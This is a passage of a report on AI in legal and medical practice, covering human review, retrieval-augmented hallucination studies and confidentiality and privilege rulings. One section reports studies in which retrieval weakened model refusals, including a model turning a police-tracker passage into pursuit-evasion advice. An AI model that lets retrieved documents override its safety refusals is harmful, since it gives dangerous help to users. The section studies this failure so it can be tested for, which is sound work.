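The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* gives a more practical list of measures. Providers would disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the output. Truthfulness would rank above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit.

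Narrow and general models differ mainly in the possible legal basis for the duty. A narrow model can be subject to the rules of its field. A teaching chatbot might have to meet education standards, and a tool that writes advertisements might fall under the rules on misleading consumers. A general-purpose model has no single field, and the nearest parallel Wachter and colleagues find is with libraries and archives, which some national laws require to keep accurate records. They also see a possible basis in a 2013 German judgment about Google's autocomplete function, which had linked a businessman's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". The court held Google responsible although its suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. But Google had to act only after someone complained, and the case concerned damage to a reputation, which most careless speech doesn't cause.

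#### How far the duty could replace review

The case for putting the main duty on providers is that their design choices cause many of the errors and only they can correct a recurring error for all users. Kalai and colleagues' account of tests that reward guessing supports this. A hospital can't change how a developer trains its model, and a pharmacist who corrects one leaflet doesn't fix the fault for other hospitals.

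*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, which fits with a suspicion that review protects the wrong party. Wachter and colleagues warned that even minimal human involvement might take a case outside the AI liability directive that the EU was negotiating in 2024.

Supporters of review have a strong answer. The provider doesn't know the case, and a duty of truthfulness wouldn't give its model access to what a client has told only his solicitor. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect technical fixes to reduce careless speech only partly in general-purpose models, so somebody still has to read the output.

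The duty would also be hard to enforce. Its proponents accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output is careless, and a regulator would need a clearer standard before fining a company. Requirements for disclosure and confidence scores look easier to enforce than a general duty to be truthful. They would also help reviewers focus on the statements with the lowest confidence scores. The provider's duty is a good supplement to review, and the disagreement is about who should carry the main burden.

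### Letting a tested system act alone

A patient who is running out of blood-pressure tablets doesn't benefit from a correct renewal until a doctor approves it. Utah is instead piloting a system in which AI handles prescription renewals and physicians review fewer of its decisions at each successive stage.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls the end point of such a process "human-out-of-the-loop", meaning that a system runs without direct human input or intervention. People may still be "in command", deciding at a high level what the system does. A state that sets the conditions for renewals keeps that kind of control even if no physician looks at a particular request.

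The argument for removing the physician has two parts. One is delay. The other is that a reviewer changes some outputs that were right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that she makes wrong. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

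Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and spoils one correct output in a hundred. She would reduce a 10% error rate to 5.9%, but raise a 1% error rate to about 1.5%. As systems improve, a reviewer has to be more careful about what she changes to avoid adding more errors than she removes.

Price holds something close to this view. He and his co-authors summarise his earlier work as arguing that medical AI will do tremendous good, that physicians will make many mistakes, and that they often won't improve what the AI does. Crootof calls this "Pollyannaish". The judges' decisions to override advice to release defendants are also evidence for this view, though Green draws the opposite conclusion about what governments should do with algorithms.

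*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise in which humans are brought in only on appeal. This concentrates expert time on disputed cases. Green's objection to after-the-fact intervention still applies, since a remedy can be slow and the harm continues in the meantime. The person affected must also suspect an error before they can appeal. An applicant who is refused a loan knows about it, but a patient whose renewal should have been stopped may not find out until she is ill.

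Staged review, as in Utah, uses an initial period of physician review to decide whether a system can act alone. Suppose physicians check 300 renewals in a row and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The state could then be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, which would still allow up to a thousand errors in 100,000 renewals. But if the physicians miss half of all errors, the same result is compatible with a rate of about 2%, so the case for removing reviewers depends on how well they catch errors. A better test would have physicians decide each case before they see the system's answer, and investigate every disagreement.

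Supporters of review also reply that the formula counts all errors alike, though one prescription renewal that causes a dangerous drug interaction may do more harm than many needless delays. So they argue that a reviewer who makes some harmless outputs worse but stops a few lethal ones is worth keeping.

They can also point out that testing requires agreement on what the right answer is. Prescription renewals come close to meeting this requirement, because the system can only renew, refuse or refer the patient to a doctor. A letter of legal advice, however, can mislead by emphasis or omission in ways that no test anticipated. Relins and Birks make this argument against testing in general, and add that results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Their argument counts against unsupervised language models at least as much as against reviewed ones. It allows for a tested system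 to act alone on narrow, repetitive decisions with reversible consequences, but gives little support for extending that to open-ended professional work.

### The questions in dispute

The supporters and their critics disagree about several matters of fact, or take them for granted:

- How often does a model still answer falsely, or go beyond its sources, when it has a closed collection? Supporters expect a clear improvement, while Wachter and colleagues count inaccurate summaries of real documents among the defects that persist.
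- Does a private deployment keep confidential information in, and does a chosen collection keep hostile text out? These critics say little about it, but the supporters' case depends on it.
- What share of wrong outputs do professionals catch, and how many right ones do they spoil? Green and Price expect poor results, and supporters expect better ones where the reviewer has a source to compare.
- Can reviewers keep up that standard at the pace their employers set, and does the model then still save any time?
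- How much harm comes from outputs that no professional ever reads?
- Can tests on past cases show how a system will behave on new ones, and after the provider updates the model?

Other disputes are about what the law requires, or should require:

- Is it enough to appoint a competent overseer, or must an organisation first prove that the oversight works?
- Does a reviewer's signature make her responsible for errors that began with the provider's design or her employer's workload?
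- Do providers owe anyone a duty to make their models truthful?
- Which decisions should the law reserve for a licensed person, however well a machine performs? California reserves denials of medical care by health insurers, while Utah is testing whether prescription renewals can do without a physician.

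## Whether answering from a closed collection prevents false answers

Answering from a closed collection often reduces a model's false answers but doesn't prevent them, and poor searching can make them more common. In Mittelstadt and colleagues' proposal, a person gives the model one vetted text to reword. A law firm or hospital has thousands of documents, so software must find the right passage before the model can reword it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this in steps, and each step can introduce errors.

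### One legal question through every step

Suppose an adviser asks an assistant whether Michigan sets weekly unemployment benefits as a share of a worker's average weekly wage. For a new claim, the answer is no. But section 421.27 of the state's code still contains a rule that sets the benefit at 67% of the average after-tax wage. That rule applies only to benefit years that began before 1 October 2000.

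The assistant's builders choose which documents it can search. If they load only statutes, it can't find rules that exist only in regulations or agency policy, such as the rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that let a claimant look for part-time work.

The software then splits each document into passages, often a paragraph long. If the split separates the 67% rate from its date, the passage with the rate looks like current law.

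The software then indexes each passage by turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding can show that the Michigan rule is about benefits and wages, but it isn't designed to record whether the rule is still in force. The builders therefore have to store dates and jurisdictions separately.

To search, the software turns the question into an embedding *q* as well, and ranks each passage embedding *p* by its cosine similarity to the question:

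cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The expired rule uses nearly the same words as the adviser's question, so it may rank above a current rule that uses different ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a real error of this sort. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

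The software keeps only the highest-ranked passages, perhaps five or sixteen. A short list may leave out the current Michigan rule, but a longer one gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse.

The model now receives the question and the selected passages and writes an answer by predicting likely text. It can go wrong even when it has the full passage, including the date. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report such an error by STARA, a research tool some of them had helped to build. STARA quoted the cut-off date in the Michigan rule but still concluded that the state uses a weekly wage method. They attribute the error partly to the question, which didn't say whether expired rules should count.

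Finally, the assistant cites section 421.27. The section exists and contains the 67% figure, so a hurried reader may accept the citation, but the section doesn't support the answer for a new claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge this link between a statement and its source. They would ask whether the source has authority in the right jurisdiction and on the right date, and whether it supports the statement.

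Small failure rates add up over many steps. If splitting, indexing, search, selection, writing and citation each worked 95% of the time, independently, all six would work for only about 74% of questions. Not all of the other 26% would get false answers, because the model might decline to answer or know the answer from its training.

### Why a selected training corpus doesn't end invention

Kalai and colleagues' proof applies even to error-free training text. In law, a genuine document can also be out of date. For decades, American courts asked whether an abortion restriction placed an "undue burden" on the woman, but the Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2022. A corpus made up only of authentic American abortion judgments would therefore contain many correct applications of the old rule and far fewer of the new one. A model trained on it that followed the most common pattern would give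 the old rule.

A collection of true statements also contains little information about what doesn't exist. For example, no judgment in any library records that Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, never existed. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for his notable opinions, it named a real case by another judge, in which the plaintiff was named William Luther.

### Commercial legal tools in 2024

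LexisNexis advertised Lexis+ AI as "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested that product and two from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). The Practical Law tool searches a smaller collection, made up of guidance by the publisher's own lawyers. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it a collection to search.

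The researchers used 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, to show that they had not picked the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would correct.

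Readers with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. They first marked each one correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the correct answers for groundedness. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

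An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. Another reader scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores and agreed with the overall result 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
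| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so the test supports the claim that retrieval helps. But part of Westlaw's and Practical Law's advantage came from declining more questions than GPT-4 did. When they gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives the 17% to 33% range alongside a hallucination rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% figure comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval.

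Many of the false answers cited real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the loan money returned. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a defendant's promise as a ruling by the court. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

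Magesh and colleagues looked for likely causes of the hallucinations by comparing the answers with the retrieved documents. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis more than Westlaw, whose model often had a relevant passage but misinterpreted it. Length probably mattered too, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words to Lexis's 219, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

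A law firm can't tell from these rates how often its own staff will get a false answer. The researchers chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and found that it clearly had not.

### What later legal tests found

None of the later tests repeats the 2024 questions, so they don't directly measure how much those products have improved. The closest to a retest is a study by Afane and colleagues, one of whom was also on the 2024 team. They tested tools that Westlaw and Lexis market for comparing the laws of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. They checked the answers against a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

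Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Both commercial tools did worse than the best generic RAG system from an earlier study, which scored 66% (70% in the paper's summary).

The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. It limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut context. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the laws. Its answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When the researchers asked it 24 of the questions again, three states at a time, 12 answers changed, and accuracy on the 24 questions rose from 66% to 83%.

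STARA scored 83%. It keeps each passage together with its definitions and cross-references, and it takes far longer than the commercial tools, about 50 minutes to survey the fifty states on one question. Its builders helped test it, so the result should be read with some caution. They raised its score to 92% after checking its apparent errors against the statutes. They didn't check the commercial tools' errors as fully, so only the 83% is comparable with the scores of 58% and 64%.

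In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built systems by pairing two search methods with four models, then asked 317 questions about two fixed texts, the GDPR in English and a national civil code in French. Depending on the system and the text, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. Systems using Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did worst. GPT-5 with a keyword search did best overall, at 8% on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR.

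Even for the best system, small error rates add up over a long answer. On the GDPR, it made about 18 claims per answer and only 1.5% of its claims were faulty, but 20% of its answers contained at least one faulty claim. That is close to the roughly 24% (1 − 0.985¹⁸) expected if faults fell at random. A lawyer who has to rely on the whole answer should therefore look at the 20%, even if a vendor advertises the 1.5%.

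The results call for caution because two of the figures seem inconsistent. For the same system on the civil code, Das and colleagues report contradicted claims in 16.6% of answers but contradicted or unsupported claims in only 8.3%, and the second figure should include the first. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, so newer ones may do better.

The 2024 tools handled questions with false premises well, but Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on such questions in a separate set of 142 written by legal experts. A closed collection gives little protection on these questions unless the model will flag the false premise to the user.

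Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a control group of lawyers. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers. A press release on Business Wire gives Alexi's accuracy as 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products scored within four points of one another, so the legal products had little or no overall advantage over ChatGPT.

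The Vals results leave out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published figures probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

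*Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently in newer models. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Practitioners still get false answers from the commercial tools. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the principle claimed. Such errors also reach the courts, as in *United States v. Farris*, an example given in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

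The best experimental systems became quite good between 2024 and 2026, while the evidence on the best-known commercial products remained poor. The quality of the search and the model now seems to matter more than whether the collection is closed.

### Medicine: the same method helps and hurts

The clearest medical evidence for restricting a model to a closed collection comes from Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. Each version answered the questions twice, first searching the open web and then searching only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists scored the answers without knowing which search had produced them.

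The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest version, and from about 80% to almost 90% for the stronger two. But only the weakest version gave far fewer outright wrong answers. For the stronger two, the gain came mostly from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones.

This test favoured the closed collection because the researchers had taken the questions from the academy's own guidelines, so the permitted websites were certain to hold the answers. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that adding documents raised a model's accuracy from 52% to 66%, but similarly cautions that its researchers knew the questions when they chose the documents.

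In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect. They ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Retrieval drew on a broad collection that included research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts judged each stage separately.

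Search was the weakest stage. Of the 16 passages retrieved for each question, only 22% were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The models then selected poorly from these passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. With retrieval, the share of its answers without factual errors fell six percentage points from 68%, while Llama's fell one point from about 40%. The experts agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error, so Llama's one-point drop may mean little.

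Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the system by training a filter to remove irrelevant passages and having the model write a first answer, which then served as a better search query. With both changes, Llama's accuracy was up to 12 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained three to seven points on two difficult sets of exam questions and nothing on three easier ones, where it already did well.

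Reviews of smaller studies also report mixed results. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations from a model's advice on the contrast agents used in medical scans. In another study, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, retrieval made two of three models less accurate.

These results are compatible, because the effect of retrieval depends on the collection and the model. Retrieval helps when the collection is narrow, contains the answer and covers a subject the model handles poorly on its own. It can hurt when the search returns loosely related text and the model would have answered correctly without it. As training makes models more accurate on their own, a collection has to be better to improve their answers. *Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested four recent models without retrieval on multiple-choice questions about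 American and Chinese drug regulation, and they got 83% to 86% right. They did worse when they had to compare the two countries, so a good collection could still help.

### Whether retrieval weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models are at least as safe when they answer from harmless documents as when they answer from memory. They used 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models, with Wikipedia as the collection.

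Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful Wikipedia articles explained only a small part of the increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets of passages contained no harmful answer, and Llama's rate with those sets was still 7.9%. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

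The researchers had told the models to use only the documents, but the models often added material from their training. The same problem can arise with subjects other than weapons. A model told to answer only from the hospital's manuals may still add other material, which may be false as well as dangerous.

An and colleagues hypothesise that the models treat a request to summarise documents as different from the tasks on which they learned to refuse. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed very safe throughout.

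*RAG-Safety-Bench*, a follow-up by Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), supports only part of the finding. They gave five open models either no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. All five gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the harmful information. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly their normal rate or below it, while Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 stayed above theirs. Random documents produced the safest answers, so extra text alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals.

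A poisons unit has good reasons to keep documents about lethal doses. It should therefore test refusals on the finished assistant using its own collection, because a provider's tests of the model alone may not apply to that setup.

### What closure costs

The most obvious drawback of a closed collection is that it may not contain the answer. Ask Practical Law AI had the smallest collection of the three legal tools, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Leaving questions unanswered can be worthwhile if it improves accuracy, but it helped very little here. Among the tool's answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

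Gaps are hard to notice because expert-made collections have them too. The Department of Labor's lawyers spend more than six months a year on their compilation, but when Afane and colleagues examined 181 answers that STARA seemed to have got wrong, they found that 135 were real laws the compilation had missed. It omitted, for example, programmes in Maryland and Vermont that let some unemployed people draw benefits while they start a business.

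If an agency loaded this compilation as its closed collection, an assistant might tell a claimant in Vermont that the state has no such programme, and cite an official federal document. The answer would be grounded in the collection but false, and a reviewer who checked it only against the collection would approve it.

Outdated material is a different problem, and deleting old documents won't always solve it. Lawyers need overruled cases to understand how the law developed, or to advise on events that took place under the old rule. The collection therefore has to mark what is no longer valid, and the model has to take those marks into account. Lexis+ AI once presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited as support the decision that overruled it.

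Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law, but Magesh and colleagues found that its assistant repeated propositions from such cases without citing them. They suspect that the software suppressed links to flagged cases after the model had written the sentence. If so, this safeguard against bad citations also removed the links that would have let a lawyer find the error.

Restricting search to chosen websites, as Masanneck and colleagues did, reduces the problem of outdated material because the sites' owners update them. However, the user organisation no longer controls exactly what the collection contains.

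A trusted collection can also take in false material by accident. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* penalised lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and he attached one of the fake cases to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. Within a few days, they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

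The choice of documents affects which point of view the answers reflect. Masanneck and colleagues, who work in Düsseldorf, counted an answer as correct if it matched American guidelines. A German hospital that restricted its assistant to the same websites would get American recommendations and would need to check whether they fit German practice. A collection from a single publisher or professional society can make answers one-sided, which Wachter and colleagues count as careless speech, and the citations will make those answers look well supported.

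The people who choose the documents may not notice false answers, especially if they also write the test questions. An assistant will look excellent if the collection contains the answer to every test question and every answer matches what its compilers believe.

### A test for a particular use

To test whether a closed collection prevents false answers in its own work, an organisation should use questions from past staff requests rather than write new ones from the documents. The sample should include questions that the collection can't answer, questions about recently changed rules, and questions that rest on a mistake. Experts should determine the correct answers using any source they trust, including sources outside the collection.

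The same model should then answer every question under three conditions: without the collection, with the collection as staff would use it, and with the right passage supplied by an expert. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* uses the first two, querying each model with and without access to a German guideline on mouth cancer. Comparing these two conditions shows what the collection adds. The third helps show whether the model failed to find the right passage or misread it. Questions that the collection can't answer need separate scoring, because the assistant should respond to them by saying that it can't find an answer.

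Experts should score each answer for correctness, support from its sources and important omissions, without knowing which condition produced it. They should count refusals separately, so that refusing to answer doesn't raise an assistant's accuracy score. Researchers should ask each question several times because answers vary. In the neurology test, when Perplexity's weakest version searched the open web, its ratings changed between runs on almost a third of the questions.

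A test also needs about 435 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false answers from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions in every condition may reduce that number. A pilot with 30 questions can reveal a very high rate of false answers, but it is too small to show that an assistant is safe.

The organisation should decide beforehand what rate of false answers it can accept, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model or someone changes the collection. If the assistant does much better when given the right passage than when it searches for itself, the organisation should spend money on search and better documents. If it still gives too many false answers when given the right passage, improving the collection won't help, and the organisation needs a better model or a narrower task.

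## Whether a private deployment protects confidential information and blocks hostile text

A private deployment can keep a confidential document from the public, and from the provider too if the organisation runs the model on its own machines. Even then, a court could still obtain the document, and colleagues who should not read it might still have access. Private deployment also does little to block hostile text, because that text usually arrives in the emails and files that staff want the model to read.

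### One document in three places

Suppose a solicitor wants a one-page summary of a note of a client interview. The client is suing her employer, and the note records her diagnosis of depression and the lowest settlement she would accept. The solicitor could use a consumer chatbot, a business service her firm pays for, or a model on the firm's own server. The table shows what usually applies to each option, though contracts vary.

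| | Consumer chatbot | Business service under contract | Firm's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the note | Provider's authorised staff, and anyone its policy lets it share data with | Provider's authorised staff, within the contract's limits | Firm's staff with access to the server or its logs |
| How long it stays there | As long as the provider's policy allows, or longer under a court order | The period in the contract, which may be zero | As long as the firm chooses, including in backups |
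| Whether it may train a model | Often, unless the user opts out | Usually not | Only if the firm decides to |
| Whom a court can order to produce it, unless privilege applies | Provider, firm or client | Provider, firm or client | Firm or client |

The federal judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, read Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of February 2025 as letting the company collect what users type and what its chatbot Claude answers, train Claude on both, and pass data to third parties, including regulators. The company could also disclose personal data in connection with a lawsuit, even without a subpoena.

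Deleting a chat may not protect the information in it. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands in order to protect user privacy* (2025) explains that the company normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. In May 2025, the court hearing the newspaper's copyright claim ordered OpenAI to keep such chats, which it had to do until late September. In January 2026, a judge in the same litigation upheld an order to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. Rakoff cites that decision to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that retains them.

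The order to keep deleted chats also shows that contract terms can affect what a provider retains. It covered ChatGPT Team, a product sold to small businesses, and software customers on ordinary terms, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or software customers whose agreements provided for no retention. The solicitor's firm therefore can't rely on having bought a "business" product and needs to read the retention clause. Many providers keep some data to improve performance or diagnose faults, according to code.europa.eu's *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text for data protection staff. A customer may struggle to change this because the provider controls the settings.

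If a provider breaks its promise not to train on the note, the firm may have a claim for damages, but other people may already know the client's diagnosis. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic, like the one at the hospital in Bonn, stops the machine from sending the note anywhere, so the protection doesn't depend on a provider's good faith. A provider that deletes each input as soon as it has answered is also using a technical limit, but the customer can't watch the deletion happen and has to trust the provider.

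A firm that runs the model in-house doesn't send confidential information to a provider, but it takes on the provider's security work. It has to install security updates, decide who may read the logs, and delete old logs. A small firm that neglects its server may well protect its clients' information less than a competent provider would under a good contract.

### Where courts draw the line

Disclosing information to a provider can also cause the client to lose privilege, which is her right to refuse to hand over confidential communications with her lawyer, even when a court would otherwise order it. Privilege doesn't apply if the communication wasn't confidential.

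#### Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to work out a defence strategy, though his lawyers had not suggested doing so. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Heppner claimed privilege, arguing that he had prepared the material to talk to his lawyers and had later shared it with them. Judge Rakoff, who knew of no earlier American case on the question, ruled against him in February 2026.

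Rakoff gave three reasons why privilege didn't apply: Claude isn't a lawyer, the conversations weren't confidential under the privacy policy, and Heppner had not been seeking legal advice in the sense the law requires. He found the third a closer question. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, he wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert helping a lawyer sometimes does. Sharing the documents later didn't make them privileged, because privilege doesn't attach retroactively. Even privileged information from his lawyers lost that protection once Heppner typed it into Claude.

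A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. It didn't protect Heppner's documents either, because he had acted on his own and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

A private deployment would have removed only some of the reasons for rejecting Heppner's privilege claim. Rakoff held that the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. But he also distinguished the chats from confidential notes a client writes for her lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. A model running on Heppner's own laptop would have involved no third party, so another court might treat its output like private notes. A shorter retention period at Anthropic would have made no difference, since the agents found the documents in his home.

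The legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't address a client or employee who uses a secure enterprise tool at a lawyer's direction. This is the most common professional arrangement. American courts have also reached different results. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which it describes as protecting AI-assisted work product.

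#### The English judges

The Upper Tribunal warned about ChatGPT because the adviser who had cited *Horleston* had been pasting in draft emails to clients to improve the wording and uploading Home Office decision letters to get summaries. He accepted that this was a data breach and undertook to tell the clients and his regulators.

A provider may store a chat and train on it, but strangers can't open it like a web page, so the tribunal overstated what happens when it said that such uploads enter the public domain. The law firm Carter Camerons quotes official guidance from October 2025 under which judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". That is a sensible precaution, but the tribunal presented much the same idea as a fact and concluded from it that the client's privilege was lost.

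Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to an uploaded document should change how barristers read the judgment. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that the judgment was the first in which an English court or tribunal commented directly on privilege and AI tools, and that the High Court is free to take a more nuanced view.

Sir Colin Birss, a senior High Court judge, has since put the point more carefully in his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). He said there may be more to learn about what public systems do with information, but nobody can assume they keep it confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system to prepare advice could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always consulted textbooks. The speech isn't binding, but it matches how the judges themselves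 work. They have a secure version of Copilot and another system developed in-house, and Birss uses Copilot to check his finished draft judgments for internal inconsistencies.

Even on a secure system, legal advice that a client gets from a chatbot without involving a lawyer might not be privileged. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the common-law privilege to advice from tax accountants. Birss took no position on whether AI should be treated differently, but he said that anyone arguing that it should would have to deal with that case.

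#### Tests based on what happens to the data

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Whether a tool learns from what users enter is a more useful test than whether it is "open source". Under the opinion, lawyers should also read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who understands them, to find out who will have access to the information.

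New South Wales has the most precise rule. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts a note by the state's Supreme Court, which applies to both open-source and closed-source models. The Supreme Court's note bans entering sensitive material, such as documents obtained by subpoena or suppressed by a court, into any generative AI program unless the lawyer responsible is satisfied that the material will stay within a controlled environment, that the supplier is under a duty of confidentiality, and that nobody will use the material to train a model. The lawyer must also be satisfied that it will be used only for the case in question, with limited exceptions such as disclosure that the law requires.

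The first version of the note, from November 2024, contained a ban without these exceptions. KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* objected that the ban appeared to stop parties from using generative AI to sort documents for a case, one of the better uses of the technology. The court replaced that version in January 2025, before it took effect. The NSW Bar Association's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the chief justice's November 2025 statement on a further review. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed the note in May 2026.

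The New South Wales conditions treat confidentiality as separate from who publishes the model's weights, and other courts could usefully copy them. Their weak point is the word "satisfied", because a lawyer who uses an outside service usually has only the contract and the supplier's documents to rely on.

### Colleagues inside the boundary

A firm can also breach the requirement to use material only in the case it came from, even if the material never leaves the firm. Suppose a firm loads an opponent's confidential accounts into an assistant that all its lawyers share. A lawyer working on a different case then asks about the same company and gets an answer based on those accounts. The law firm Piper Alderman similarly warns that, under the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), entering information into a ringfenced tool may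 still breach an obligation if someone later uses the output for another purpose.

Formal Opinion 512 applies the same reasoning to a tool that learns from its inputs and is used by only one firm. Such a tool could reveal one client's information to lawyers who act for another, including lawyers the firm has barred from the first client's case. Those lawyers might then pass it on without knowing where it came from.

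Search is one of the two main ways private text can reach the wrong colleague. Many organisations have files that too many people can open, such as a salary spreadsheet in a shared folder. The file may stay unread for years because nobody knows where it is. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it as soon as someone asks what the managers earn, without bypassing any access rule. The organisation should correct the folder's permissions and have the search software check each user's permissions before it passes any text to the model. Instructing the model to keep salaries secret is a weaker safeguard, because the model has already received the figures and may repeat them.

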